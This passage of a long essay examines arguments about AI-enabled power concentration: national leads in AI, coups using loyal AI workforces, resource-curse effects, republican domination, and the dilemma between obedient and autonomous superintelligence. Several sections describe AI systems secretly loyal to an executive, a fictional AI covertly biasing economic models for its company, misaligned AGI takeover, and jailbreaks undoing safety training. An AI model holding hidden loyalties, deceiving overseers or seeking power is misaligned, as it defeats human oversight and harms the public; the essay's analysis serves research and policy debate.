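Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think either country might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

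But a rival would have to detect the leader's progress quickly. In the example of the two countries six months apart, the leader is ten times ahead about three months after its intelligence explosion begins. That is not long for a government to notice, believe its spies, and decide to bomb the other country. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and agreed warnings partly for this reason, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. MAIM makes a decisive advantage harder to get but doesn't reliably prevent one.

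### How large the leads are in 2026

According to Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic once told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far, the leads look real but fairly small.

The best public measurement concerns hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests of AI cyber skills into one index. It found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. These leads are relative to a trend line, so they don't measure how long OpenAI would need to catch up with Anthropic.

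Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Anthropic also used part of its lead to help others defend themselves, by giving selected organizations access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

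Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind on some tasks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes an independent evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 competitive with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Kimi came out in late January, about two months after Opus 4.5, but its weaker results on vulnerabilities mean the true lag was longer. Uren still thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a computer at their desk.

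The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a seven-month lead would make the first holder's AI about 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival's. That may be a serious advantage in hacking, but it is far from enough for world domination.

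Supporters of the dominance doctrine can correctly reply that they never expected domination before the intelligence explosion. The leads of 2026 give a rough idea of L, the number of months between competitors, but they are much weaker evidence of how small d could become. If d fell to one month, the same seven-month lead would amount to a factor of 128.

Some signs suggest that d is falling. The Institute estimated it at eight months in November 2025, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both well outpaced even the February figure, although The Decoder notes that this may have been a one-time jump. The use of coding agents in AI engineering may also be a sign, but Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence recursion" for research that AI does entirely by itself, which excludes any amount of help to human engineers. Premise 2 is therefore plausible but not established, and it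 is considerably weaker against nuclear powers than against everyone else.

### A company as the first holder

Private companies are building the most capable systems, so the first holder could well be a company. Forethought thinks one company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still calls the possibility "strikingly plausible".

If a company sells access to its best system, competitors can train their own models on the answers, and customers can use the system to catch up in other industries. Keeping the system to itself protects the company's lead but gives up the revenue that pays for the next data centre, a trade-off that a government could avoid. A company rich enough to do without customers might prefer secrecy, and its rivals might then not find out how far behind they were.

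A company that held superintelligence first would also start without an army or a nuclear deterrent. Beating the other companies would give it a monopoly, which is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Before it could threaten foreign governments, it would need its own government's help or a way to escape that government's control. At the moment, any government that hosts a data centre can send the police to switch it off.

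## Could the holder escape the checks at home?

Most checks on powerful people depend on other people being willing to enforce them. The police can switch off a data centre only if they are willing to do it. When a court rules against a president, officials have to carry out the judgment, even if she tells them not to. Premise 3 is that these checks would not bind the holder of an obedient superintelligence, mainly because the superintelligence could do the work of the people who might refuse orders.

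### Why rulers need other people

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that he received an order to drag the lawmakers out of the building and did not carry it out. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

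Dictators need cooperation too. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them. Company bosses depend in a similar way on boards and senior executives. Leaders also depend on the people who do the work. Rose Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million today. Whoever runs such a project has to persuade these people that it is good, or at least acceptable.

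A plotter also has to persuade people that the plot will work. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so he acts on what he expects the others to do. A forum post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, argues that democracies prevent coups partly by spreading veto power across many offices, and partly through professional norms and a shared sense of who the legitimate leader is. All of this assumes that the plotter needs a lot of human help. The post observes that nobody designed this need for help as an obstacle, and that AI could remove it.

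Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a president can postpone an election only if ten offices, such as the electoral commission, the army and the tax authority, all cooperate, and that each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, her chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If obedient AI runs seven of the offices, only three can still refuse, and her chance rises to 0.8³, or about 51%.

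The early replacements would not look very alarming. Automating the first three offices raises her chance of success from 11% to 21%, whereas automating the last three raises it from 51% to 100%. Her chance also depends on which offices stay human. If the last three run by people each had only an even chance of complying, she would succeed 12.5% of the time, hardly more than when people ran all ten.

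The least realistic assumption is that the offices decide independently. If they all watched each other and made the same choice, she would succeed 80% of the time without any AI. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. Human refusal is therefore a less reliable check than the 11% suggests, and a plotter might need to automate only a small part of the army.

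### Loyal machines

The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. The most straightforward danger it describes is that an institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. A head of state might insist that the army's AI systems follow her orders rather than the law. She could then do what Yoon could not, because no commander would be in a position to block her orders to the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the similar example of a dictator who uses robot soldiers and police to put down uprisings.

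The loyalty could also be hidden. A company's chief executive might have its AI systems secretly serve him while they appeared to serve their users. Hadshar told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. If the company then supplied the government and the army, the president might believe she was the holder when the chief executive was.

The report's other concern is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion or hacking, while everyone who might oppose them had only weaker ones. They would not need a formal position in the army or civil service to start.

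An automated army can't mutiny, but somebody might steal it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack could give the attacker control of such an army, whereas a conventional attack would only destroy it. The thief could be a foreign enemy, an insider at the manufacturer or a politician. This risk would make the holder less secure, but it wouldn't help the public much, because they would be under the thief's power instead.

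Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armies are slow to buy new technology. Hadshar agreed that they can be, but said a slow start might leave an army with little practice at vetting AI when a crisis forced it to hurry. The Manhattan Project, she said, took only four or five years. The warning is fair, but a slow start would also give a legislature years to decide whom the AI should obey.

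A head of state would not need an intelligence explosion, or even a single dominant supplier, to escape the checks at home. Hadshar thinks a government could buy AI systems from several equally good companies and make the systems loyal to its leader. The checks could therefore fail in a country with no lead over its foreign rivals, so premise 3 might be true even if premise 2 were false.

Successful alignment would also remove the plotter's fear that the AI might turn on them. Hadshar counts this fear among the reasons power might stay distributed.

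### Elections that decide little

Hadshar also describes how a few people could come to control a democracy without a coup. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and where money is invested, and shape what people believe.

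The holder could escape the checks at home without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. A government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies.

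Hadshar compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of states that live on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. By her rough figures, oil provides about 90% of state revenue in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the country's wealth as its own, and about 70% in the Gulf states. Norway gets about 30% from oil and is a healthy democracy. The comparison doesn't show why Norway escaped the curse. Its institutions may have been strong enough when the money arrived, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI. Or 30% may be too small a share to cause the problem, in which case Norway's example would offer little reassurance, because Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually.

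People without jobs would also lose the power to strike. Hadshar thinks some workers might gain leverage first, because AI could replace office workers long before manual workers. Manual workers would then be in great demand, perhaps for years, and could use that time to win stronger institutions.

Qureshi pointed out that retired and unemployed people can vote in today's democracies even though they produce little. Hadshar accepted that beliefs about equality matter, but she did not want to rely on them alone. Most people don't live in democracies, and AI might change what people believe very quickly. Pensioners are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every democracy so far has needed the work of millions of its other voters and could not ignore them.

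### What counts as extreme, and how likely it is

People who study "extreme power concentration" usually mean something larger than a few oligarchs running a country. Stead and Hobbs's definition requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Hadshar defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. She notes that seizing one government would not be enough, because even the most powerful government today does not make all those decisions.

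Torges uses a stricter test in his estimate of about 23%, which Forethought published on 26 November 2026. He counts only futures that fewer than 25 people control, so he would leave out a world ruled by a party of several hundred people, which Stead and Hobbs might well count.

Heads of government account for most of the 23%. Torges thinks the two likeliest routes begin with an autocracy that gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or with an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mainly because Torges thinks a company's own government could notice its growing strength and step in.

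These figures don't measure premise 3 by itself. An autocracy that overtook the democracies would owe its position largely to its lead over foreign rivals, which premise 2 covers. The democratic leader with a corporate partner is a better test of premise 3, because she would have to escape a working legislature, courts and press.

Torges gives wide ranges, and his model is based on his own guesses, so it can make them consistent but not more reliable. For example, if a hypothetical route had four steps, each with a 50% chance, the whole route would have about a 6% chance. Raising each step to 70% would make it 24%. Few people could say confidently whether a future general staff would be 50% or 70% likely to give in.

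The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century with alignment solved. Someone who gave that even odds would put the chance from the same routes at about 12%. That would still be a serious risk, and there is no obvious reason to think Torges guessed too high rather than too low. His reason for ranking governments above companies is more useful than the total, because other people can examine it.

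### Governments against companies

Torges is clearly right that a government can stop a company at present, but Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* how this might change. Just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, governments will need AI to protect people from AI, and eventually every army might depend on it completely. A government whose defences all ran on one company's systems could not shut the company down without disarming itself. A government with several suppliers would be much safer, and Cotra notes that the leading companies are currently within a few months of each other.

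A company could also defeat its government without an open confrontation. Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional story in which the United States puts AI development under a council of officials and executives. A company called Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power used for American AI, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. The AI has been secretly favouring Apex, but weaker systems can't detect the bias. The story depends on the government having no comparable AI of its own.

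Governments may also choose not to use the power they have. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority will receive the results or punish anyone. A later government could still impose real oversight, unless it had come to depend on the companies by then.

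Stronger oversight could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves. Torges attributes most of the risk to heads of government, so a state that took over a dangerous company might only replace one holder with a more dangerous one.

Some of the groundwork for abuse by governments already exists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that features that help authoritarian rule, such as centralised databases and gaps in oversight, also appear in democracies. These features don't require very advanced AI. The study is about how people design and use these systems, so it does not show that any democracy has lost the ability to correct them.

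### Whether the other checks would hold

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentrated power does not by itself prove permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways to correct abuses would fail.

Citizens, courts and legislatures could use AI too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens with AI agents that check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that AI has become a crucial tool of repression but also helps people to organise, resist and expose corruption. But Hadshar expects the powerful to have better models, more data and far more computing power than everyone else. If one supplier were well ahead, she adds, only its own AI might be able to check its systems for hidden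 loyalties.

Even excellent AI would help these institutions mainly to find out what a leader was doing and to argue against it. South Korea's lawmakers knew what Yoon was doing as soon as he announced it, but they still needed a commander who would not have them dragged out. A court with superhuman lawyers would still need somebody to enforce its judgments. If machines loyal to the president had replaced the soldiers and police, she could ignore the court. It would be safe only if the machines obeyed the law instead of her, and that depends on design and governance, which fall under premise 5.

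Leaks by insiders would be most useful early on. While people still train the army's AI, a leader who wanted to change whom it obeyed would need some of them to help or ignore the change. One engineer could warn the legislature while it still had human soldiers on its side. Once AI did the training, fewer people would know, and Hadshar worries that AI systems might have no good way to blow the whistle themselves. After the army had become fully automated, a leak might not change anything, even if it revealed everything to the public.

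Qureshi's broadest objection was that almost nobody wants extreme power concentration, including most of the people who are powerful now and would lose out. Hadshar answered that events might move too fast for them, or that they might not be able to tell an ordinary backroom deal from one that would permanently remove them from power. They might be busy with a war or mass unemployment, and some might accept a lot of money to stay quiet. Opposition could plausibly fail in these ways, but that doesn't show that it would. Hadshar conceded that she would expect institutions to respond in time if change came at the speed people are used to.

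Premise 3 is therefore most convincing when the holder is a head of government who already commands the army and can, before anyone makes rules about whom the machines obey, replace the people who might refuse orders. It is much less convincing when the holder is a company whose government can buy equally good AI from somebody else.

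## Is unchecked power wrong even when it is used well?

Suppose a holder escapes every check, at home and abroad. According to premise 4, either she will eventually abuse her power, or her power wrongs people even if she never abuses it. The first version depends on how people behave when nobody can stop them, and some people are optimistic about that.

### Why a secure ruler might be kind

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, makes the optimistic case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). He accepts that power has usually gone with cruelty, but he blames the competition for power and thinks that "secure power probably purifies". Past rulers who lost power often lost their lives too. They needed their subjects' labour and land, and their advisers lied to them. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he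 would triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd argues that someone who had an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would fear nobody, need nobody's work and have an honest adviser.

On this view, the ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than malice. A ruler who cares about a subject's welfare a hundredth as much as his own will help if the subject gains more than a hundred times what the ruler gives up. Few reforms would have met that condition for a Russian nobleman living off his serfs, but almost any would for a ruler who could make everybody rich by giving one order. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* likewise suggests that abundance could leave most people all right even under a dictator.

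Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and of a truly horrible one at 1–10%. He admits these are guesses and would prefer that nobody build such a system until people understand more. He defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks giving many people an AI capable of taking over the world would be worse.

By the same arithmetic, however, a ruler who gives his subjects a hundredth of the weight he gives himself will hurt them whenever his pleasure is worth more than a hundredth of the harm. A superintelligence could make food and houses cheap, but a ruler who wants the whole planet to share his religion can get that only by harming the people who don't share it. A commenter on Herd's post objected that good people won't hurt others even when somewhat tempted, so taking away some temptations doesn't make anyone good. Herd replied that most powerful people have more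 empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer be a motive. This is a fair answer about money, but it doesn't address the desire for admiration, which Herd himself lists among the risks.

He also concedes that powerful people are probably somewhat worse than average, and that competition for power favours bad people. If there is only one ruler, the character of whoever wins matters much more than the goodwill of the average person.

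Other critics doubt that comfort would improve the ruler. One imagines a three-year-old ruler whose AI gives him whatever he asks for. He never faces a difficulty unless he requests one, and his mind doesn't mature unless he requests that too. He would be perfectly safe, but few people would expect him to grow into a good man. Adults often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it, but a superintelligence could keep the ruler distracted. Herd expects him to hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon and to ask his AI whether they have a point, but he might instead ask it to stop passing on the criticism.

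Even an honest adviser has to choose what to bring up. One AI might keep pointing out contradictions in the ruler's moral views until he became a utilitarian. Another might tell him, correctly, that he would be happier if he studied Confucius or joined a church. Herd expects most people to arrive at "roughly libertarian utilitarianism" if they reflect long enough. That is a very specific prediction, and few people hold that view now. If the ruler's values a century later depend on how his AI frames moral questions, the people who trained the AI may have shaped those values as much as he did.

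### Whether power corrupts

Psychologists have tested whether power changes people, though only on a small scale. In 1972 David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated company. Some could change the workers' pay or fire them, while others could only try to persuade them. The students with more power tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of the workers' performance and preferred to keep their distance.

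A 2015 study by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues came closer to measuring corruption. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. The second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. More honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

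Herd could fairly reply that these leaders earned money by behaving badly, which his ruler would have no reason to do. The studies are evidence against the idea that decent people stay the same when they gain power, but they can't show how total security would affect a person, because no experiment can make somebody the secure ruler of the world.

The historical evidence has the same limitation. Herd uses late Russian serfdom to argue that nobles exploited people for money and were rarely sadistic, but he says he learned about the period entirely by asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence. King Leopold II is a better test. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament. In the Congo, which he ruled as his personal property from 1885 to 1908, his agents used forced labour, hostage-taking and mutilation to get rubber, and probably millions of people died.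 His temperament can't explain the difference, because the same man ruled in both places.

Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, and Herd may be right that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need it. Leopold's case shows that a ruler's good behaviour under a constitution is little evidence of how he would treat people who have no recourse. It can't show how he would have treated the Congolese if he had wanted nothing from them. Abuse is therefore a serious danger, but the evidence doesn't justify Friederich's near-certainty that it would happen if one person kept the power forever. His argument is stronger if the power passes from one holder to another.

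### One ruler's idea of the good

A ruler who never abused anyone might still waste most of what a superintelligence could do, because she would have only her own idea of what was worth doing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that about 10,000 to a million people should hold power if the aim is a future close to the best possible one, assuming they differ from each other as much as people picked at random.

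One of the models behind this estimate concerns the resources of space. Most powerholders are happy with a pleasant life in our own galaxy. A few, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", have the right values and want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing beings. A few rivals want those galaxies for something incompatible. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the share of the possible value that humanity achieves is

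B / (B + R)

and it is about zero if there are no bodhisattvas. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler then achieves 0.01% of the possible value on average, a hundred rulers achieve about 1%, and 10,000 achieve about 43%. Adding more helps only a little, because the average can't rise above 50%.

Having more rulers could also help them fund things they all care about slightly. If each values a shared good a thousandth as much as a private project, none will fund it alone, but a deal becomes worthwhile once at least 1,000 of them agree to contribute. Rulers who are equals could also improve each other's thinking by pointing out mistakes, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from people who depend on him. Forethought expects most of the benefits of this kind to come from moving from one ruler to somewhere between 10 and 100.

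Diversity also has drawbacks. More rulers may mean more conflict and a greater chance that one of them is a "destroyer", willing to set off a catastrophe that ruins the future for everyone. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do this, but if one could, adding rulers beyond about 10,000 would do more harm than good in the model.

All these figures are very uncertain. Forethought estimates that between one person in a million and one in four is a bodhisattva, and at one in four even a lone ruler would have a decent chance of being one. The members of a small group that seized power would probably also be much more alike than people picked at random, so fifty generals might add little diversity. Herd sets a lower standard, calling a future good if the people living in it, and many thoughtful people today, would approve of it. A ruler could easily meet that standard and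 still leave distant galaxies empty. In any case, the argument supports having many rulers rather than one, which is no reason to forbid superintelligence altogether.

### The pets of kind owners

The second version of premise 4 doesn't depend on how the ruler behaves. It comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome and holds that being free means having no master. On a more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* tests that view with the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so gets into trouble less and less often. If freedom meant only an absence of interference, he would be getting freer, although he has only become better at pleasing his master.

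Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or threatening to do any of these things. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions still dominates her if he lets her say what she likes at election time, because she is speaking with his permission. Domination matters most when it affects basic liberties, such as speech, association and movement. On this view, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

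A master can also control people without ever interfering. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave will probably shape his actions to suit his master because he expects trouble if he doesn't.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to superintelligence. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make such computers friendly. Sparrow replies that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Even a dog that can roam the whole house can do so only as long as its owner allows it.

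Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a friendly AI even if it interfered only in their interests. He says that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can contest it and, in the end, resist it. He thinks people would be unfree even under an AI that would never want to harm anyone, because it could still harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. In his view, only an AI that was incapable of wanting to harm them would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

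### When a person gives the orders

Sparrow is writing about an AI that rules on its own account. If the AI instead obeyed a person, such as a president, that person would hold the power, and Sparrow's argument would be simpler. He has to ask whether a machine with fixed desires is really an agent, but a president clearly is one, and no engineer could guarantee that she would never change her mind.

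People under a human master have another complaint. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking beneath another person. Pettit explains that Kolodny believes only individual human beings can stand in this relation. In Kolodny's sense, then, someone could be subordinate to a person who commanded a superintelligent machine, but not to the machine itself or to a company that owned it.

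Pettit and Kolodny disagree about what a well-meaning holder of power could do about it. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, a powerful person can presumably end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse her power. She can't end domination that way, because domination lasts as long as the power does.

Reform may be easier, however, when a human commands the AI. People can usually reform an institution that dominates them by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that these remedies fail when the domination comes from the gap in ability between an AI and its overseers. If the AI is obedient, people can still try to change who commands it, at least until the person in command has made herself impossible to remove.

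Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody can have the kind of freedom Pettit describes. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, none of whom could overpower him alone, though any two could together. The slave still depends on their goodwill. Everybody's neighbours could also join together to overpower them, so on Pettit's account everybody is always unfree. If Simpson is right, domination is a poor reason to oppose superintelligence in particular.

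Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. In his later paper, Pettit distinguishes between an agent who can already interfere and the mere possibility that such an agent will appear. Neighbours who have never thought of forming a mob are only a possible agent of this kind, but the holder of a superintelligence can already interfere. Even if Simpson is right about the neighbours, the cases differ because the neighbours would have to find each other, agree on a plan and risk being caught, while the holder would only have to give an order.

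### A doctor nobody could stop

Suppose a retired doctor commands the only superintelligence in the world. She uses it to cure malaria, cancer and dementia, and is free to stop at any time. She interferes with no one and never will, though she could.

The first version of premise 4 gives no reason to object to her, because the example rules out abuse, but on the second version she dominates everyone on Earth.

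*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) describes a similar case invented by the philosopher Matthew Kramer. A giant is clever and strong enough to subjugate her whole village, but she hates the idea and moves to distant hills. Kramer thinks it is a mistake to call the villagers unfree when she will almost certainly not interfere. *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (Kramer, 2010) explains the harm of ordinary domination differently. A subject may be free to defy his ruler or to do the things that punishment would prevent, but not both. The doctor punishes nobody, so her patients lose no such combination of choices.

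Boccacci accepts that a kind master might leave a slave with as many options as before, or more, but argues that domination still makes those options less valuable. This seems to describe the doctor's patients better than calling them slaves does. They can do everything they could do before, and live longer, but they have a reason to be careful around her.

How careful they need to be depends on what she could take away. If she publishes her cures and any factory can make them, her patients will keep them whatever she does next. If every dose has to come from her machine, she could withdraw the treatment, and removing an option counts as interference on Pettit's definition. People might then avoid criticizing her even though she has never asked them to. She could also publish everything and dismantle the machine, which would end the domination and leave the cures.

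Republicans can treat avoiding domination as one good among others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. It gives the example of parents, who have a lot of unchecked power over their children. Hardly anyone wants to abolish families, but children were better off once the law gave them some rights against their parents. Similarly, the doctor's patients should want the cures with as little unchecked power as possible. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

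If the cures and the power couldn't be separated, domination alone would not justify giving up the cures. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. It would be very hard to tell the parents that their children had to die so that nobody would depend on a doctor who was never going to hurt anyone. Patients who would rather refuse still have a grievance, because they would remain under the doctor's power even if they turned down the medicine.

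In practice, nobody could know that she would never hurt anyone, and the risk that she would might outweigh even these cures. But this objection repeats the first version of premise 4.

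## The choice between an obedient and an autonomous superintelligence

The doctor has power over her patients because her machine will do whatever she tells it to. Suppose its engineers had instead built it to refuse any order that would hurt people, and she could not change this. Her patients would have little to fear from her. But the machine would decide what counted as hurting people, and if it decided badly, no one could overrule it.

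An obedient superintelligence gives power to whoever controls it, while one that doesn't obey holds that power itself and might be humanity's master even if it is friendly. Premise 5 of the power argument includes the claim that no design avoids this dilemma.

### The passage Bill Joy quoted

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay in Wired magazine, brought the dilemma to a wide audience. Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage about a future in which machines do everything better than people.

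The passage considers two cases. In the first, people hand all their decisions to machines, one by one, because the machines decide better. This happens without a rebellion or a formal surrender, and eventually society is too complicated for humans to run without the machines, so "turning them off would amount to suicide". In the second, humans keep control, but the large systems belong to "a tiny elite" that no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everybody else. A kinder one might keep them fed, give them hobbies and provide psychological treatment if they became dissatisfied, which would reduce them to "the status of domestic animals".

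Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. It came from *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), which Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote under the name "FC". Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought he was criminally insane but saw some merit in this argument.

The argument assumes that human control means control by a tiny elite, and doesn't consider machines that answer to a large public. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and even the search for some kinds of knowledge, as the United States had given up biological weapons. This is close to a permanent ban, but concentrated power was not his main reason for it. He was more worried about extinction, and about self-replicating technologies that would let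 a few individuals cause mass destruction.

### Takeover or misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine whether the dilemma can be avoided. They think a misaligned AGI might take over from humanity and an aligned one might help its operators do so, and they consider objections to both claims.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects to the takeover claim. Some power helps with most goals, he argues, but an extreme amount may not help more than a moderate amount, and trying to conquer the world has drawbacks. A system might do better by specialising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior system could conquer the world with little difficulty. Developers also have reasons to build systems with open-ended goals, such as maximizing pleasure, for which more power is always useful. And a system could seek power as well as specialise, just as people drink water to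 stay alive but also look after their health in other ways.

Another objection is that an AGI might not pursue any goal consistently. Training might instead give it habits that different situations trigger, like the quick, unreflective part of human decision-making. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system would probably still learn to plan, because planning is useful, and that the habits that survive training because they work could include grabbing power. They also compare misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth. If the aliens could enslave us, we would be alarmed even if every theory about their motives was flawed.

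These replies show that a takeover is a serious possibility, which is all that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim. They concede that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if it had limited goals or no general ability to plan.

Their objection to the misuse claim matters more for the power argument. Friederich argued that an aligned AGI by definition does what its operators want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this depends on whom the AGI is aligned with. An AGI aligned with a small group gives no weight to what anyone else wants. But if it is aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out, and misuse no longer follows from the definition alone.

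It also matters whether an AI's goals change when its user's do. If the president who wants to postpone an election has an AI with "dynamic" alignment, it adopts her new goal. An AI with "static" alignment keeps the goals she had when engineers trained it, which may have included holding elections on time. Static alignment makes a long plot harder to carry out, but people also change their minds for good reasons, and a static system can then soon become misaligned.

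Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the problem is a tradeoff that depends on the circumstances, not a strict dilemma. Other things being equal, better alignment makes a takeover less likely and misuse more likely. But alignment comes in degrees, and some kinds might reduce one risk without adding to the other. Other kinds could make misuse easier while barely changing the risk of a takeover.

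A simple formula shows what the tradeoff means for a ban. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence obeys, m the chance that an obedient one leads to catastrophic misuse, and t the chance that a disobedient one leads to a catastrophic takeover. The total risk is

pm + (1 − p)t

Suppose that m is 20% and t is 60%. If p is one half, the total risk is 40%, and perfect obedience would cut it to 20%. Alignment research would be well worth doing even though it made misuse more likely. But it could never reduce the risk below m, so keeping a ban after alignment is solved would be justified only if m stayed unacceptably high, and better governance could lower it. The formula simplifies by treating obedience as all or nothing.

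### How alignment techniques can help the wrong people

Whether there is a tradeoff in practice depends on how developers align AI. Companies mostly train their systems to give answers that people, or another AI, rate highly, usually for being helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers can also change a system's internal workings directly, for example to make it more or less honest.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find that none of this reliably prevents misuse. Users keep discovering "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around the training, and a tiny amount of further training can undo it. They also argue that these techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that nobody had trained to be helpful and honest would be little use to a terrorist or a dictator. The inventors of one technique, constitutional AI, warned that their method made it "easier to train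 pernicious systems".

Anyone who can chat with a system can try to jailbreak it, but changing its goals usually requires deeper access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider misuse by designers, or by a government or dictator who coerces them, the most straightforward danger. This weakens the hope of aligning AGI with everyone, because even if a company did so, someone with access could then use the same techniques to align the system with himself.

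An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably be good at it, but companies may not want to sell an assistant that resists its users. Many safety researchers also want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it. Anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it.

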